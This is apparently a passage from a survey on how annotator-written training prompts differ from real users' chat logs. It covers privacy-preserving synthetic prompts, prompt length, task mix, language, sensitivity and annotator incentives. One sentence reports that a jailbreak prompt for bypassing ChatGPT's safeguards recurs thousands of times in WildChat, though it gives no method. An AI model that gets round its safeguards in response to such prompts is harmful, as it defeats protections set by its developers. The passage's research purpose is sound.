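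Anthropic did not train on consumer chats before it changed its policy in 2025, according to Loizos (2025) in *Anthropic users face a new choice*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The setting applies to new and resumed conversations. Anthropic keeps the data of users who agree for five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse, and does not use deleted conversations in future training. The change does not cover Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

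Opt-outs and exclusions change the prompt distribution when they affect some kinds of prompt more than others. Let uₖ be the share of kind k among all messages, and aₖ the fraction of those messages that the developer may use. The share of kind k in the usable log is then

sₖ = aₖuₖ / Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ.

Suppose 40% of messages concern office work and 60% concern private life. If 70% of the office messages come through business plans that the developer excludes, usable office messages make up 12% of all messages. If 20% of the private messages come from people who opted out, usable private messages make up 48%. Office work is then 12/60, or 20%, of the usable log, half its share of all messages. Removing the same fraction of both kinds, however large, would not have changed the mix.

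Deletion may distort the mix in a different way, because people can delete individual conversations. Those they delete are likely to include the most private ones, perhaps about an illness or a dispute at work. Outsiders cannot measure this distortion because they have access to neither the deleted messages nor the remaining ones.

Developers can fill some of these gaps from other sources. Nvidia added to HelpSteer2 a small number of its own prompts for summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a given text, because businesses need these tasks and ShareGPT rarely contains them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work.

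### Synthetic prompts fitted to private logs

A developer may not want annotators to read users' messages, even with the users' permission. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) found at least a thousand sensitive passages in about 12,000 prompts that Chatbot Arena had released after trying to remove personal information. OpenAI also acknowledges, in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, that some personal information may remain in its datasets.

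Removing names and addresses does not stop models from leaking other private details. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted invented drug names in artificial medical records (*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, 2026). Models trained on scrubbed records generally leaked these names about as readily as models trained on the originals, because the scrubbing tool did not classify drug names as personal information. Using a language model to replace every unusual detail with a plausible fictional one worked much better, but it offers no formal privacy guarantee.

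Yu and colleagues replaced the prompts altogether, using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. A procedure M meets this standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one prompt and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is the small probability allowed for that protection to fail. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 180,000 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. During training, they limited each prompt's influence and added random noise. The model then generated a million synthetic prompts.

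The synthetic prompts did not match the mix of real ones, so the researchers sorted them into 1,000 clusters by meaning. They counted how many real prompts were closest to each cluster, added noise to the counts, and sampled synthetic prompts in proportion to the noisy counts. This second step weakened the privacy guarantee only slightly, raising ε from 5.94 to 5.98.

To test the prompts, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the results. GPT-4 then compared its answers to 800 held-back real prompts with those of a baseline model, which had trained on prompts from FLAN, a public collection of standard language tasks:

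| Training prompts | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Real, no privacy protection | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.94, not matched to the real mix | 62.7% |
| Real, with noise added during training, ε = 5.94 | 60.7% |

Replacing the real prompts lowered the result by 1.1 percentage points at the weaker privacy setting and 3.3 at the stronger one. Matching the mix had a larger effect, adding about five points with almost no loss of privacy. But the best result has a loose privacy guarantee. With ε at 5.98, one person's prompt could make some outcomes almost 400 times as likely, compared with about 18 times at 2.91. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so someone who sent fifty has weaker protection.

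This experiment tested supervised fine-tuning. In a second experiment, the researchers used an existing reward model to train a smaller model with reinforcement learning, and the synthetic prompts gave much the same results as real ones. They did not collect human judgements of answers to the synthetic prompts, so any loss of quality in a reward model trained on such comparisons remains unknown.

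Whole conversations are harder to imitate. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that never read the private chats and received only a noisy score for how closely its synthetic chats resembled them. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on 2,000 conversations and tested how often it correctly predicted the next token of real WildChat conversations. It was right 51.0% of the time after training on real chats, 45.4% after training on the synthetic ones with ε at 4, and 33.0% after training on chats the generator wrote before it had learned from the scores.

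In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) instead used private comparisons to learn which answers people prefer, then applied those preferences to new answers to public prompts. This uses the privacy budget only on the judgements, but the developer loses the users' mix of prompts, which is often the reason for using logs.

These methods preserve unusual requests least well. In Yu and colleagues' procedure, the noise added to each cluster's count had a standard deviation of 10, which barely affects an average cluster of 180 real prompts but overwhelms the count for a cluster of five. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deliberately excludes texts that few others resemble. It generates text only from regions of meaning that many users' texts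 share, and aims to avoid producing anything close to a rare text. A request that only a handful of people make is the easiest to trace back to them, so a developer who protects their privacy this way loses the request from the training data.

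## How do annotators' prompts differ from users' prompts?

Developers take this trouble over real messages because they expect annotators to write something different. InstructGPT is a good place to check, since OpenAI published figures for labellers' and customers' prompts from the same project. The prompts in its fine-tuning data had these lengths in tokens:

| | Labellers' prompts | Customers' prompts |
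|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 12,845 | 1,533 |
| 25th percentile | 42 | 19 |
| Median | 324 | 67 |
| Mean | 437 | 153 |
| 75th percentile | 673 | 186 |
| Mean length of the answer | 38 | 88 |

Few-shot prompts inflate the length figures for labellers' prompts, which seem far longer than users' prompts. OpenAI turned each few-shot prompt into several long training items. Suppose a labeller writes a plain 20-token prompt and a few-shot prompt with a 20-token instruction and five examples, each with a 50-token question and a 10-token answer. The few-shot prompt becomes five items, each containing the instruction, four complete examples and the remaining question, or 20 + 4 × 60 + 50 = 310 tokens. The six items average 262 tokens, although one of the labeller's two prompts was only 20 tokens long.

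The short answers fit this explanation, since a prompt that ends with a tweet to classify needs only a one-word reply. OpenAI did not publish separate lengths for plain prompts, so it is unclear whether labellers wrote longer requests than customers when the labellers weren't asked to include examples.

Length also depends on the task. Among InstructGPT's prompts, the median request for a summary had 284 tokens, because it included the text to summarise, while the median open question had 18. Differences in average length between two sets of prompts therefore partly reflect the mix of tasks in each.

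### Length in chat datasets

In datasets of ordinary chat, users' messages are usually the longer ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, compared their logs with five other datasets:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Mean tokens per message | Standard deviation | Exchanges per conversation | Share in English | Messages flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 15 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.01% |
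| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33 | 70 | 2.3 | 56% | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Website visitors | 70 | 143 | 2.0 | 78% | 3.08% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared chats | 94 | 626 | 3.5 | 92% | 0.16% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 261 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.00% |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 296 | 1,609 | 2.5 | 53% | 6.05% |

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote messages about half as long as those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a ninth as long as those in WildChat. But Dolly's experts wrote longer messages than users did in LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareGPT.

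WildChat's mean is a poor guide to the length of a typical message, because the standard deviation is more than five times as large. If 1% of messages had 16,000 tokens and all the others had 137, the mean would be 296 and the standard deviation about 1,580, close to the real figures. The mean is also higher because a quarter of the messages are in Chinese or Russian. Llama 2's tokenizer, which the researchers used, usually splits text in those languages into more tokens than English text with the same meaning.

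Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, used the same tokenizer and found a similar order. Prompts averaged 18.9 tokens in Anthropic's crowdworker data, 36.9 in OpenAssistant, 52.3 in an early Chatbot Arena release and 69.5 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The crowdworkers were talking to an earlier model than the Arena visitors were, so the datasets differed in more than who wrote the prompts.

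*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators' prompts averaged 44.5 tokens overall, with 36.4 for general English and 113.8 for coding. Coding made up only 7% of the comparisons. If Meta had ordered more coding comparisons, the overall average would have risen without any change in how annotators write.

In Nvidia's datasets, by contrast, the prompts taken mainly from users are shorter. Those in HelpSteer2, which came mostly from ShareGPT, averaged 713 characters, while those in HelpSteer, the first of the series, averaged 2,492. However, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *HelpSteer* that the annotation company Scale AI created only about half of that dataset's 10,459 prompts, and that templates generated the rest.

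Nvidia wanted extra prompts for summarising, rewriting, extraction, classification and answering questions about a given text, because OpenAssistant had few of them. Such prompts are long because they usually contain a document. The HelpSteer2 paper later described HelpSteer's prompts as exclusively document-based business tasks, but the original HelpSteer paper also lists open questions, brainstorming and free writing. HelpSteer2's average prompt length of 713 characters doesn't represent ordinary ShareGPT use either, because Nvidia removed code and non-English prompts, sampled evenly across about 1,000 topics and gave the most complex prompts double weight.

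How a prompt is defined can change which dataset appears to have longer prompts. Wang and colleagues report an average of 794 characters for prompts in Anthropic's data, twice their figure for OpenAssistant. By Zheng and colleagues' token count, Anthropic's prompts are half as long as OpenAssistant's. The character count probably includes the earlier conversation, and the token count probably covers only a single message.

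These figures show that whether annotators' or users' prompts are longer depends largely on the annotators' instructions. Annotators asked to start a chat tend to write a sentence or two, while those asked for worked examples or document tasks write prompts longer than most users' messages.

### Number of turns

Annotators' instructions affect the length of their conversations just as much. Dolly and HelpSteer contain only single prompts. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators to hold longer conversations, which averaged 3.8 turns, close to the 3.9 in its Llama 2 data. Real users' conversations average 2.0 turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.2 in the early Chatbot Arena release. In WildChat, about 59% of conversations end after a single exchange, but 3.7% last more than ten.

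*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of a paid session from the effect of an assigned task, because its paid participants chose their own tasks. The study recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each had two 10-minute periods to use a chatbot for anything they liked, while noting why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The median conversation had eight turns, compared with two in both the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M logs. Turns include the chatbot's replies, so participants typically sent four messages per conversation and users in the logs typically sent one.

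The participants had longer conversations than users in the two public logs, even though nobody assigned them a topic. They extended or built on the previous task in 57% of their messages. But they had agreed to spend time with a chatbot and record their thoughts, whereas users in the public logs could leave as soon as the first answer was good enough, or useless. The participants also used much newer models. Paid sessions can therefore provide many examples of long conversations but a poor estimate of how often users have them.

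ShareGPT is the exception among the logs, with 3.5 exchanges per conversation, perhaps because people preferred to share longer ones.

### Task mix

Open-ended text generation made up 45.6% of customers' prompts in InstructGPT, followed by open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). The five tasks that Nvidia emphasised in HelpSteer together made up only 19% of these prompts. OpenAI did not publish the same breakdown for labellers' prompts, so this comparison is between OpenAI's customers' prompts and Nvidia's instructions to its annotators.

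*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,024 tasks drawn from WildChat, with a mix of categories close to the original, with the 805 tasks in AlpacaEval, which come from several datasets made for training assistants. More than half of AlpacaEval's tasks are requests for information. Only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics, and about 20 are requests for recipes. WildBench has a more even mix, with more planning, creative writing and data analysis. In one of its tasks, a user requests a complete file structure for a realistic business simulation game that runs in a terminal.

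But logged prompts can be just as lopsided. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena Hard, a test set its developers selected from Chatbot Arena's logs.

Even larger logs differ in their mix of prompts. Zhao and colleagues classified 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that 61.9% were writing assistance and 6.7% were coding. Zheng and colleagues grouped 100,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M by topic and found that coding and software were the most common. Their method left out very short and very long prompts, and two of the 20 groups contained so many near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted them. The methods therefore account for some of the difference, but developers who relied on different logs would order very different mixes of prompts.

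Academic datasets differ from users' requests more than the two logs differ from each other. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, a different team from InstructGPT's) used GPT-4 to label 94,145 ShareGPT samples and compared them with 2,911 English-language research datasets. More than two-thirds of the datasets were for question answering or text classification. ShareGPT users most often asked for help with writing (21.3%) and coding (19.9%). They also asked for analysis (7.3%), discussion (3.8%), advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%), which the research datasets seldom covered.

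That comparison is better evidence about researchers than about annotators, because many research datasets consist of news or Wikipedia text with labels attached. It also counts every dataset equally, regardless of how often it is used. Still, a developer that takes prompts from such datasets, as many early open projects did, will have few examples of someone asking what to do about a difficult father or how to drive an electric car from London to Nice.

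Users also revise their prompts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) describes people in WildChat who kept returning to edit the same story prompt, taking it in new directions. Tests of story writing usually contain short, fixed prompts, such as a film outline. Deduplication would remove many of the users' variations, even though they show which details people care enough about to change.

### Language

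Neither source is consistently more multilingual. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote 44% of their messages in languages other than English, slightly less than WildChat's users (47%) and far more than LMSYS-Chat-1M's (22%). *Chatbot Arena* reports 23% for its first months. Software classified at least 96% of the prompts from InstructGPT's customers and labellers as English.

These shares depend mainly on who a project reached and which languages it accepted. Counts of languages are even less reliable. Zheng and colleagues list 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues, using different detection software, list 65 in the same dataset. In their own logs, Zhao and colleagues counted a language only if it appeared in more than 100 prompts.

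### Ambiguity and wording

Labels in InstructGPT's data weakly support the idea that users leave more out of their prompts than annotators do. OpenAI's labellers marked 5.1% of the fine-tuning prompts as ambiguous, compared with 7.9% of the reward-model prompts. Labellers had written most of the fine-tuning prompts, while most of the reward-model prompts came from customers. The gap was smaller in the validation sets, at 6.4% and 8.0%.

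Volunteers also often leave out necessary information. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) had a language model classify 600 English prompts from OpenAssistant. The model judged more than 23% so under-specified that a good answer would be difficult without more information. For example, one person asked for parking near 72nd Street without naming the city. Herlihy and colleagues treat this as evidence about real users, but OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote their prompts for a dataset.

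*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar share in a sample of 3,580 queries, 70% of them from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labelled 18% as missing essential information and only 2% as having more than one meaning. Another 76% were open-ended, meaning that many different answers could be good. The sample also included questions written by experts, and the researchers did not report results by source. The 23% and 18% figures also rest on different definitions and classifiers, so the gap between them doesn't show that volunteers write vaguer prompts than Arena visitors.

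Users' wording is often abrupt even when the request is clear. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) divided each of 211,414 WildChat requests into the task, supporting material, any role for the model, and the remaining words, which frame the request. Many requests consisted of a bare command and a pasted text. Users used a smaller share of their words for framing than Wikipedia editors or StackExchange members did when making requests of other people. This held even when the researchers left out the bare commands.

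Developers who train models on forum questions, as Meta did for Llama 2, are using requests that contain more pleasantries than those of chat users. Users' wording also changes with experience. Among 2,092 people who used WildChat's service for more than two weeks, later requests more often combined a task with context. The study did not cover annotators, so it does not show whether they write more politely or only at greater length.

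### Sensitive content

Users' prompts are far more often sensitive than the prompts labellers write for general training. Customers supplied 11% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning prompts and 80% of its reward-model prompts. Labellers marked 0.9% of the first set and 6.9% of the second as sensitive. If each source had the same rate in both sets, about 9% of customers' prompts would be sensitive and almost none of the labellers'. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its labels during the project, did not label every prompt, and counted few-shot prompts several times.

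Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent or hateful text, on their six datasets. It flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 0.53% in OpenAssistant and none in Dolly. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual. People could use WildChat's service without an account, which probably encouraged such messages.

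ShareGPT is an exception, as the tool flagged only 0.16% of its messages, a smaller share than in OpenAssistant, presumably because people seldom publish their most embarrassing chats. A few heavy users can raise the share of flagged messages. One prompt for bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards, copied from the internet, appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users.

Developers can decide how much sensitive material annotators write. For Llama 2, Meta had safety annotators write adversarial prompts. These prompts reflect what annotators think a dangerous request looks like, and they may not resemble the sexual role-play that makes up much of the flagged material in WildChat.

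### Difficulty

The tasks in WildBench look much harder than those in older test sets. Its queries average 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena Hard, 202 in MT-Bench (a set of 80 hand-written questions) and 165 in AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval includes a question about the capital of Australia, while one WildBench user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with statistics and references to ancient Indian history.

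Much of this gap comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the tasks. They removed messages of fewer than 10 tokens, had three language models rate the difficulty of the rest, and dropped every task that all three rated easy or very easy. They then had people remove nonsensical requests. WildBench therefore shows that a large log contains many hard prompts, but not how hard the average prompt is.

The difference in complexity is modest even with that filter. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rate prompt complexity from 1 to 5, and WildBench averaged 4.31 and MT-Bench 3.85. WildBench's prompts were more than five times as long (499 tokens against 92), so length added less to rated complexity than one might expect.

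Nvidia's earlier comparison had no such filter, but it compared users' prompts from LMSYS with prompts written by a language model, Mixtral. Answers to the LMSYS prompts scored lower. None of these studies compares an unfiltered sample of users' prompts with prompts that annotators wrote for preference training.

### Which differences recur

All these measures could miss differences that nobody thought to count. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, used a classifier that learned from the text which features distinguish the datasets. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, removed the assistants' replies, and deleted giveaways such as the placeholders that replace names in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The classifier identified the right dataset from the remaining text 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

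Anthropic's crowdworker data stood out most. In pairwise tests, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, classifiers distinguished it from each of the other six datasets with at least 95% accuracy. Users of different services evidently also write differently, since classifiers could tell the other datasets apart with accuracies from 63% (two releases of WildChat) to 90% (WildChat and a collection of publicly shared chats).

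Length and number of turns helped the classifier little. On three of the logged datasets, it was right 39% of the time when given only the number of turns and words, compared with 33% for guessing and 72.5% with the full text. When Suh and Chang selected conversations so that pairs of logged datasets matched in task, topic, type of follow-up and length, accuracy fell by only three to six points. A developer could therefore commission prompts from annotators that match a log on every measure in this section and still get text that differs from the log.

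The crowdworkers' prompts may stand out for several reasons. Anthropic's data comes from a small workforce using one company's models in 2022, and it includes attempts to provoke harmful replies. Because it was the only one of the seven datasets written by paid annotators, the experiment can't separate the effect of paying people from these other factors.

Sensitive content is the most consistent difference across these comparisons. It is rare in general-purpose prompts written by annotators and common in logs that people did not choose to publish. Users' prompts also tend to vary more in length. The standard deviation of length is 1.5 times the mean for InstructGPT's customers and 1.0 times for its labellers. It is 1.2 times the mean in HelpSteer2 and 0.7 times in HelpSteer. LMSYS-Chat-1M is an exception, with about the same relative spread as OpenAssistant. Average length, number of turns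 and language do not differ in a consistent direction, and the share of coding prompts varies greatly between logs. The available comparisons are too weak to show a general difference in ambiguity or difficulty.

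## Why do annotators write the prompts they write?

Users write prompts because they want the answers, but annotators write them because it is their job, and they usually have no use for the answers. Annotators also rarely have their own material to work on, such as a contract to summarise or a spreadsheet to fix. Bai and colleagues reproduce a message that Anthropic sent its regular crowdworkers partway through its 2022 programme. It suggested copying in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, or having the model rewrite a Reddit post in the style of the New York Times. Nobody needs the results of such prompts, and the text is public, but they call on the same skills as a user's request.

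### Questions from people who know the answer

Researchers ran into this problem before chat models existed, in datasets of factual questions. For *SQuAD* (2016), crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The developers asked them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. Even so, the writers often borrowed part of the paragraph, as Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) observe in *Natural Questions*.

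People who write a question with the answer in front of them seldom ask anything the text leaves out. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions this way, and when others tried to answer them, at least one marked a question as unanswerable in just 2.6% of cases. Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead used queries that people had typed into Google. They gave annotators each query with a Wikipedia page from the top search results, and the annotators found a passage that answered it only 49% of the time.

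The source of the questions can change which system looks best. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) compares two ways of finding the right passage in Wikipedia: a standard formula that matches words, and a neural network that learns to match meaning. These are the percentages of questions that each system answered exactly right:

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Writer knew the answer | Word matching | Learned retriever |
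|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | Older search logs | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers with the passage | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

Word matching did better only when the question writers already knew the answer, because they put hints into their questions. The gap on SQuAD was large partly because its questions come from only 536 articles, and on a second set of SQuAD questions the gap was 1.6 points. Still, a developer who tested only on SQuAD would have picked the system that does worse for people searching for something.

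Natural Questions is also a filtered sample of searches. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only queries of at least eight words that several people had sent, and their filters removed most questions beginning with "how to", which are a natural thing to ask a chat model.

In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) argue that developers should collect data from people who would benefit from the system. One of their examples is Spider, a dataset of questions about databases. Its developers had 11 computer science students write 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases to cover a range of query types. The students weren't looking for information, and some of their questions read like database code translated into English.

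In another example, sighted crowdworkers wrote questions about photographs for a dataset called VQA, and the questions were meant to stump a "smart robot". When another project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken, the questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Models built for VQA questions performed poorly on VizWiz questions. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of who asks, because the blind participants were not asked to stump a robot and their photographs were often of poor quality.

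### Instructions and examples

Annotators who have to invent requests draw ideas from their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 question datasets. On average, 73% of the examples that crowdworkers saw shared one short word pattern, and about 61% of the questions they then wrote had the same pattern. In Quoref, "What is the name" and close variants appeared in 36% of the examples and almost 60% of the resulting questions.

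Parmar and colleagues ran a small test with 10 graduate students in the field to see whether the pattern was simply the natural way to ask that kind of question. When the instructions for questions about the duration of events included examples, 68% of the participants' questions used "how long", compared with 38% without examples. For the Quoref task, the share with the dominant pattern was 32% with examples and 8% without. Examples therefore seem to explain much of the repetition, though "how long" remained common without them.

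These habits made models look slightly better than they were. Smaller models trained on the full datasets scored 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. For larger models, the scores were 54.8 and 53.4.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers the same kind of cue in its message to them. It suggested asking the model "Who are you?" and nonsense questions, such as why it is important to put machine screws in pasta. If crowdworkers followed these suggestions as readily as Parmar and colleagues' participants followed examples, the dataset contains more of these questions than users would ask.

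Instructions can also leave too much out. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who took a job through Mercor, which sells training data. Several hundred people on her project were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Managers would not tell her whose model it was or what the project was for, so she had to guess who the users were as well as what they might want.

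### Pay

SQuAD asked crowdworkers to spend four minutes on each paragraph and write up to five questions about it. A crowdworker who wrote all five had 48 seconds for each, including the time to mark the answer. The pay was $9 an hour, or about 12 cents per question at that pace. People working that fast are likely to write down the first question that occurs to them.

Anthropic hired its regular crowdworkers through two websites, Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers were paid per task, while Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour. The two groups were similar in size, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to these workers' willingness to take on more work and partly to the fee per task, which rewarded quicker conversations. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations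 on Upwork. Paying per task can therefore hurry the people who write prompts and give the fastest of them the largest share of the dataset.

Annotators still face time pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with people who worked for the data company Outlier and its competitors, and reports that companies reduce workers' pay for overtime. Nearly all of the interviewees trained language models, for instance by writing prompts. Katya, who worked at the better-paid end of the market, spent several hours on each task. More time lets annotators write more elaborate prompts, but it doesn't give them a reason to need the answers.

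### A few people write most of the data

Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of Anthropic's early data. If they contributed equally, each wrote 4%, and the chance that two randomly chosen comparisons came from the same person in this group was 20 × 0.04², or 3.2%. The chance would be higher if they contributed unequally. For InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts, OpenAI limited each customer to about 200 prompts, which kept the chance that two prompts came from the same customer below 0.7%.

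A small group of annotators leaves out many kinds of experience. None of the 28 regular crowdworkers who answered Anthropic's survey was 55 or older, so requests about living on a pension would have come mostly from imagination.

Prolific writers also have recognisable habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained a model to identify the five most prolific writers in each of three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers, using only the text. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications, the model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for these writers on CommonsenseQA. It scored below 0.5 on MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples from 380 people.

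They then tested whether models did worse on questions by writers who were not in the training data. In OpenBookQA, where one person had written 24% of the questions, they set aside all the questions from a group of five less prolific writers and trained on the rest. For all five groups they tried, accuracy on the group's questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

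Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers just ask harder questions. They set aside one prolific writer's questions at a time, then moved up to 30% of them into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA because the model had learned the writer's habits. The change in MNLI was marginal.

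The crowdworkers in these datasets also wrote the correct answers, so their style could give an answer away. In a preference comparison, a model writes the answers, which removes that problem. But when the same person writes the prompt and picks the winner, as at Anthropic, a reward model could recognise a prolific writer's prompts and learn that person's taste. It would then look accurate on held-out comparisons from the same people. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on writers who contributed nothing to the training set. OpenAI similarly kept all of each customer's prompts in the same split.

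### The rule against repetition

Real requests are repetitive. Someone who uses a chatbot at work might ask it to tidy up 40 emails in a month. An annotator who is told not to repeat tasks can ask for that once or twice before having to find other subjects, and the later ones are likely to be less like anything the annotator would ask for at home. Bai and colleagues suspected that they had caused this effect in experienced crowdworkers by discouraging repetition, but they did not measure it.

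Anthropic also chose which crowdworkers to keep partly for the variety of their conversations. Variety helps a developer cover many tasks with few prompts, but the resulting prompts don't show how often people ask for each task.

### Prompts from chatbots

Annotators can now ask a chatbot for ideas or have it write the whole prompt. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed text from language models in those answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey.

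Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two earlier estimates. In one, an estimated 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. In the other, 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions. These figures cover many kinds of written answers, so the rate for prompts could be higher or lower. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI in their work on OpenAI's models. Contractors do more than write prompts, so this evidence is also indirect.

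Annotators do have an incentive to write prompts with chatbots, especially when working faster earns them more and they have no request of their own. If they did, the prompts would be less varied than those people write unaided, since language models tend to write more uniformly. A developer would struggle to remove the chatbot-written prompts because no detection tool is reliable. The researchers who had noticed such text relied mostly on its style and on suspiciously fast work.

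### The case for authored prompts

A developer may need prompts that current users don't send, and can hire people with the knowledge to write them. 凤凰网 cites Mercor's own figure of about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. AFP describes a growing need for annotators with specialised knowledge of mathematics, chemistry or less common languages, both to write material for models and to judge the models' responses. A chemist can write a problem that exposes a subtle error, while a student who needs help with the same chemistry might not think of the problem or notice the error.

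Developers can also choose which gaps in user traffic annotators should fill. For *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020), annotators wrote questions in 11 languages. The training set has 17,613 questions in Kiswahili and only 9,211 in English, a ratio that few products would get from their traffic. One annotator asked in Bengali about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English-language sources seldom mention.

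The same goes for tasks that models cannot yet do, since people tend to stop asking for things that don't work, and for attacks that a developer wants to prepare for before anyone tries them. Even Anthropic's question about machine screws is useful, because although users rarely ask anything so absurd, they do ask questions based on less obvious mistakes, which a good model has to correct.

Writers also know what they meant. In an example from Clark and colleagues, someone who asks what sugar is made from may want either its chemical formula or the plants it comes from. An outside judge has to guess which, but the writer can choose the answer that serves their purpose. For Natural Questions, annotators had to reject queries they found ambiguous or incomprehensible, although the people who typed them presumably knew what they wanted.

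This last advantage exists only if the writer wanted something. A person who typed the sugar question only to complete a task may have had neither meaning in mind. Expertise has a similar limit. Spider's writers were proficient in database queries, which may be one reason their questions sounded like code.

### Changing the writing task

The best-measured remedy is to make writers curious. Clark and colleagues showed annotators only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write questions they wanted answered. The questions could stray from the subject, so an article about apples might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. English questions shared an average of 0.38 words with the text around their answers, compared with 0.91 in MLQA and 1.52 in XQuAD, two datasets whose English questions came from SQuAD or a similar procedure. Half of the annotators'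 English questions had an answer in the article that Google returned, close to the 49% for the real searches in Natural Questions.

Parmar and colleagues' test supports removing examples from the instructions, at least for short factual questions. They suggest that where writers need examples, each writer should see a different random selection from a varied pool built from earlier contributions.

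Use-case briefs have had mixed results. *ConditionalQA* (2021), a dataset of questions about UK policies, had crowdworkers invent a situation in which they would want to read a document, then mark which details they had mentioned. Its developers found that marking the details made the questions much more specific. But writers can also copy a detailed brief into their prompts. De Vries and colleagues describe MultiWOZ, a dataset whose writers followed scripts for booking restaurants and hotels. One writer nearly repeated the script, asking for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would just type "Chinese restaurant". Even the looser scenarios in Airbnb's survey led to longer queries than real users typed.

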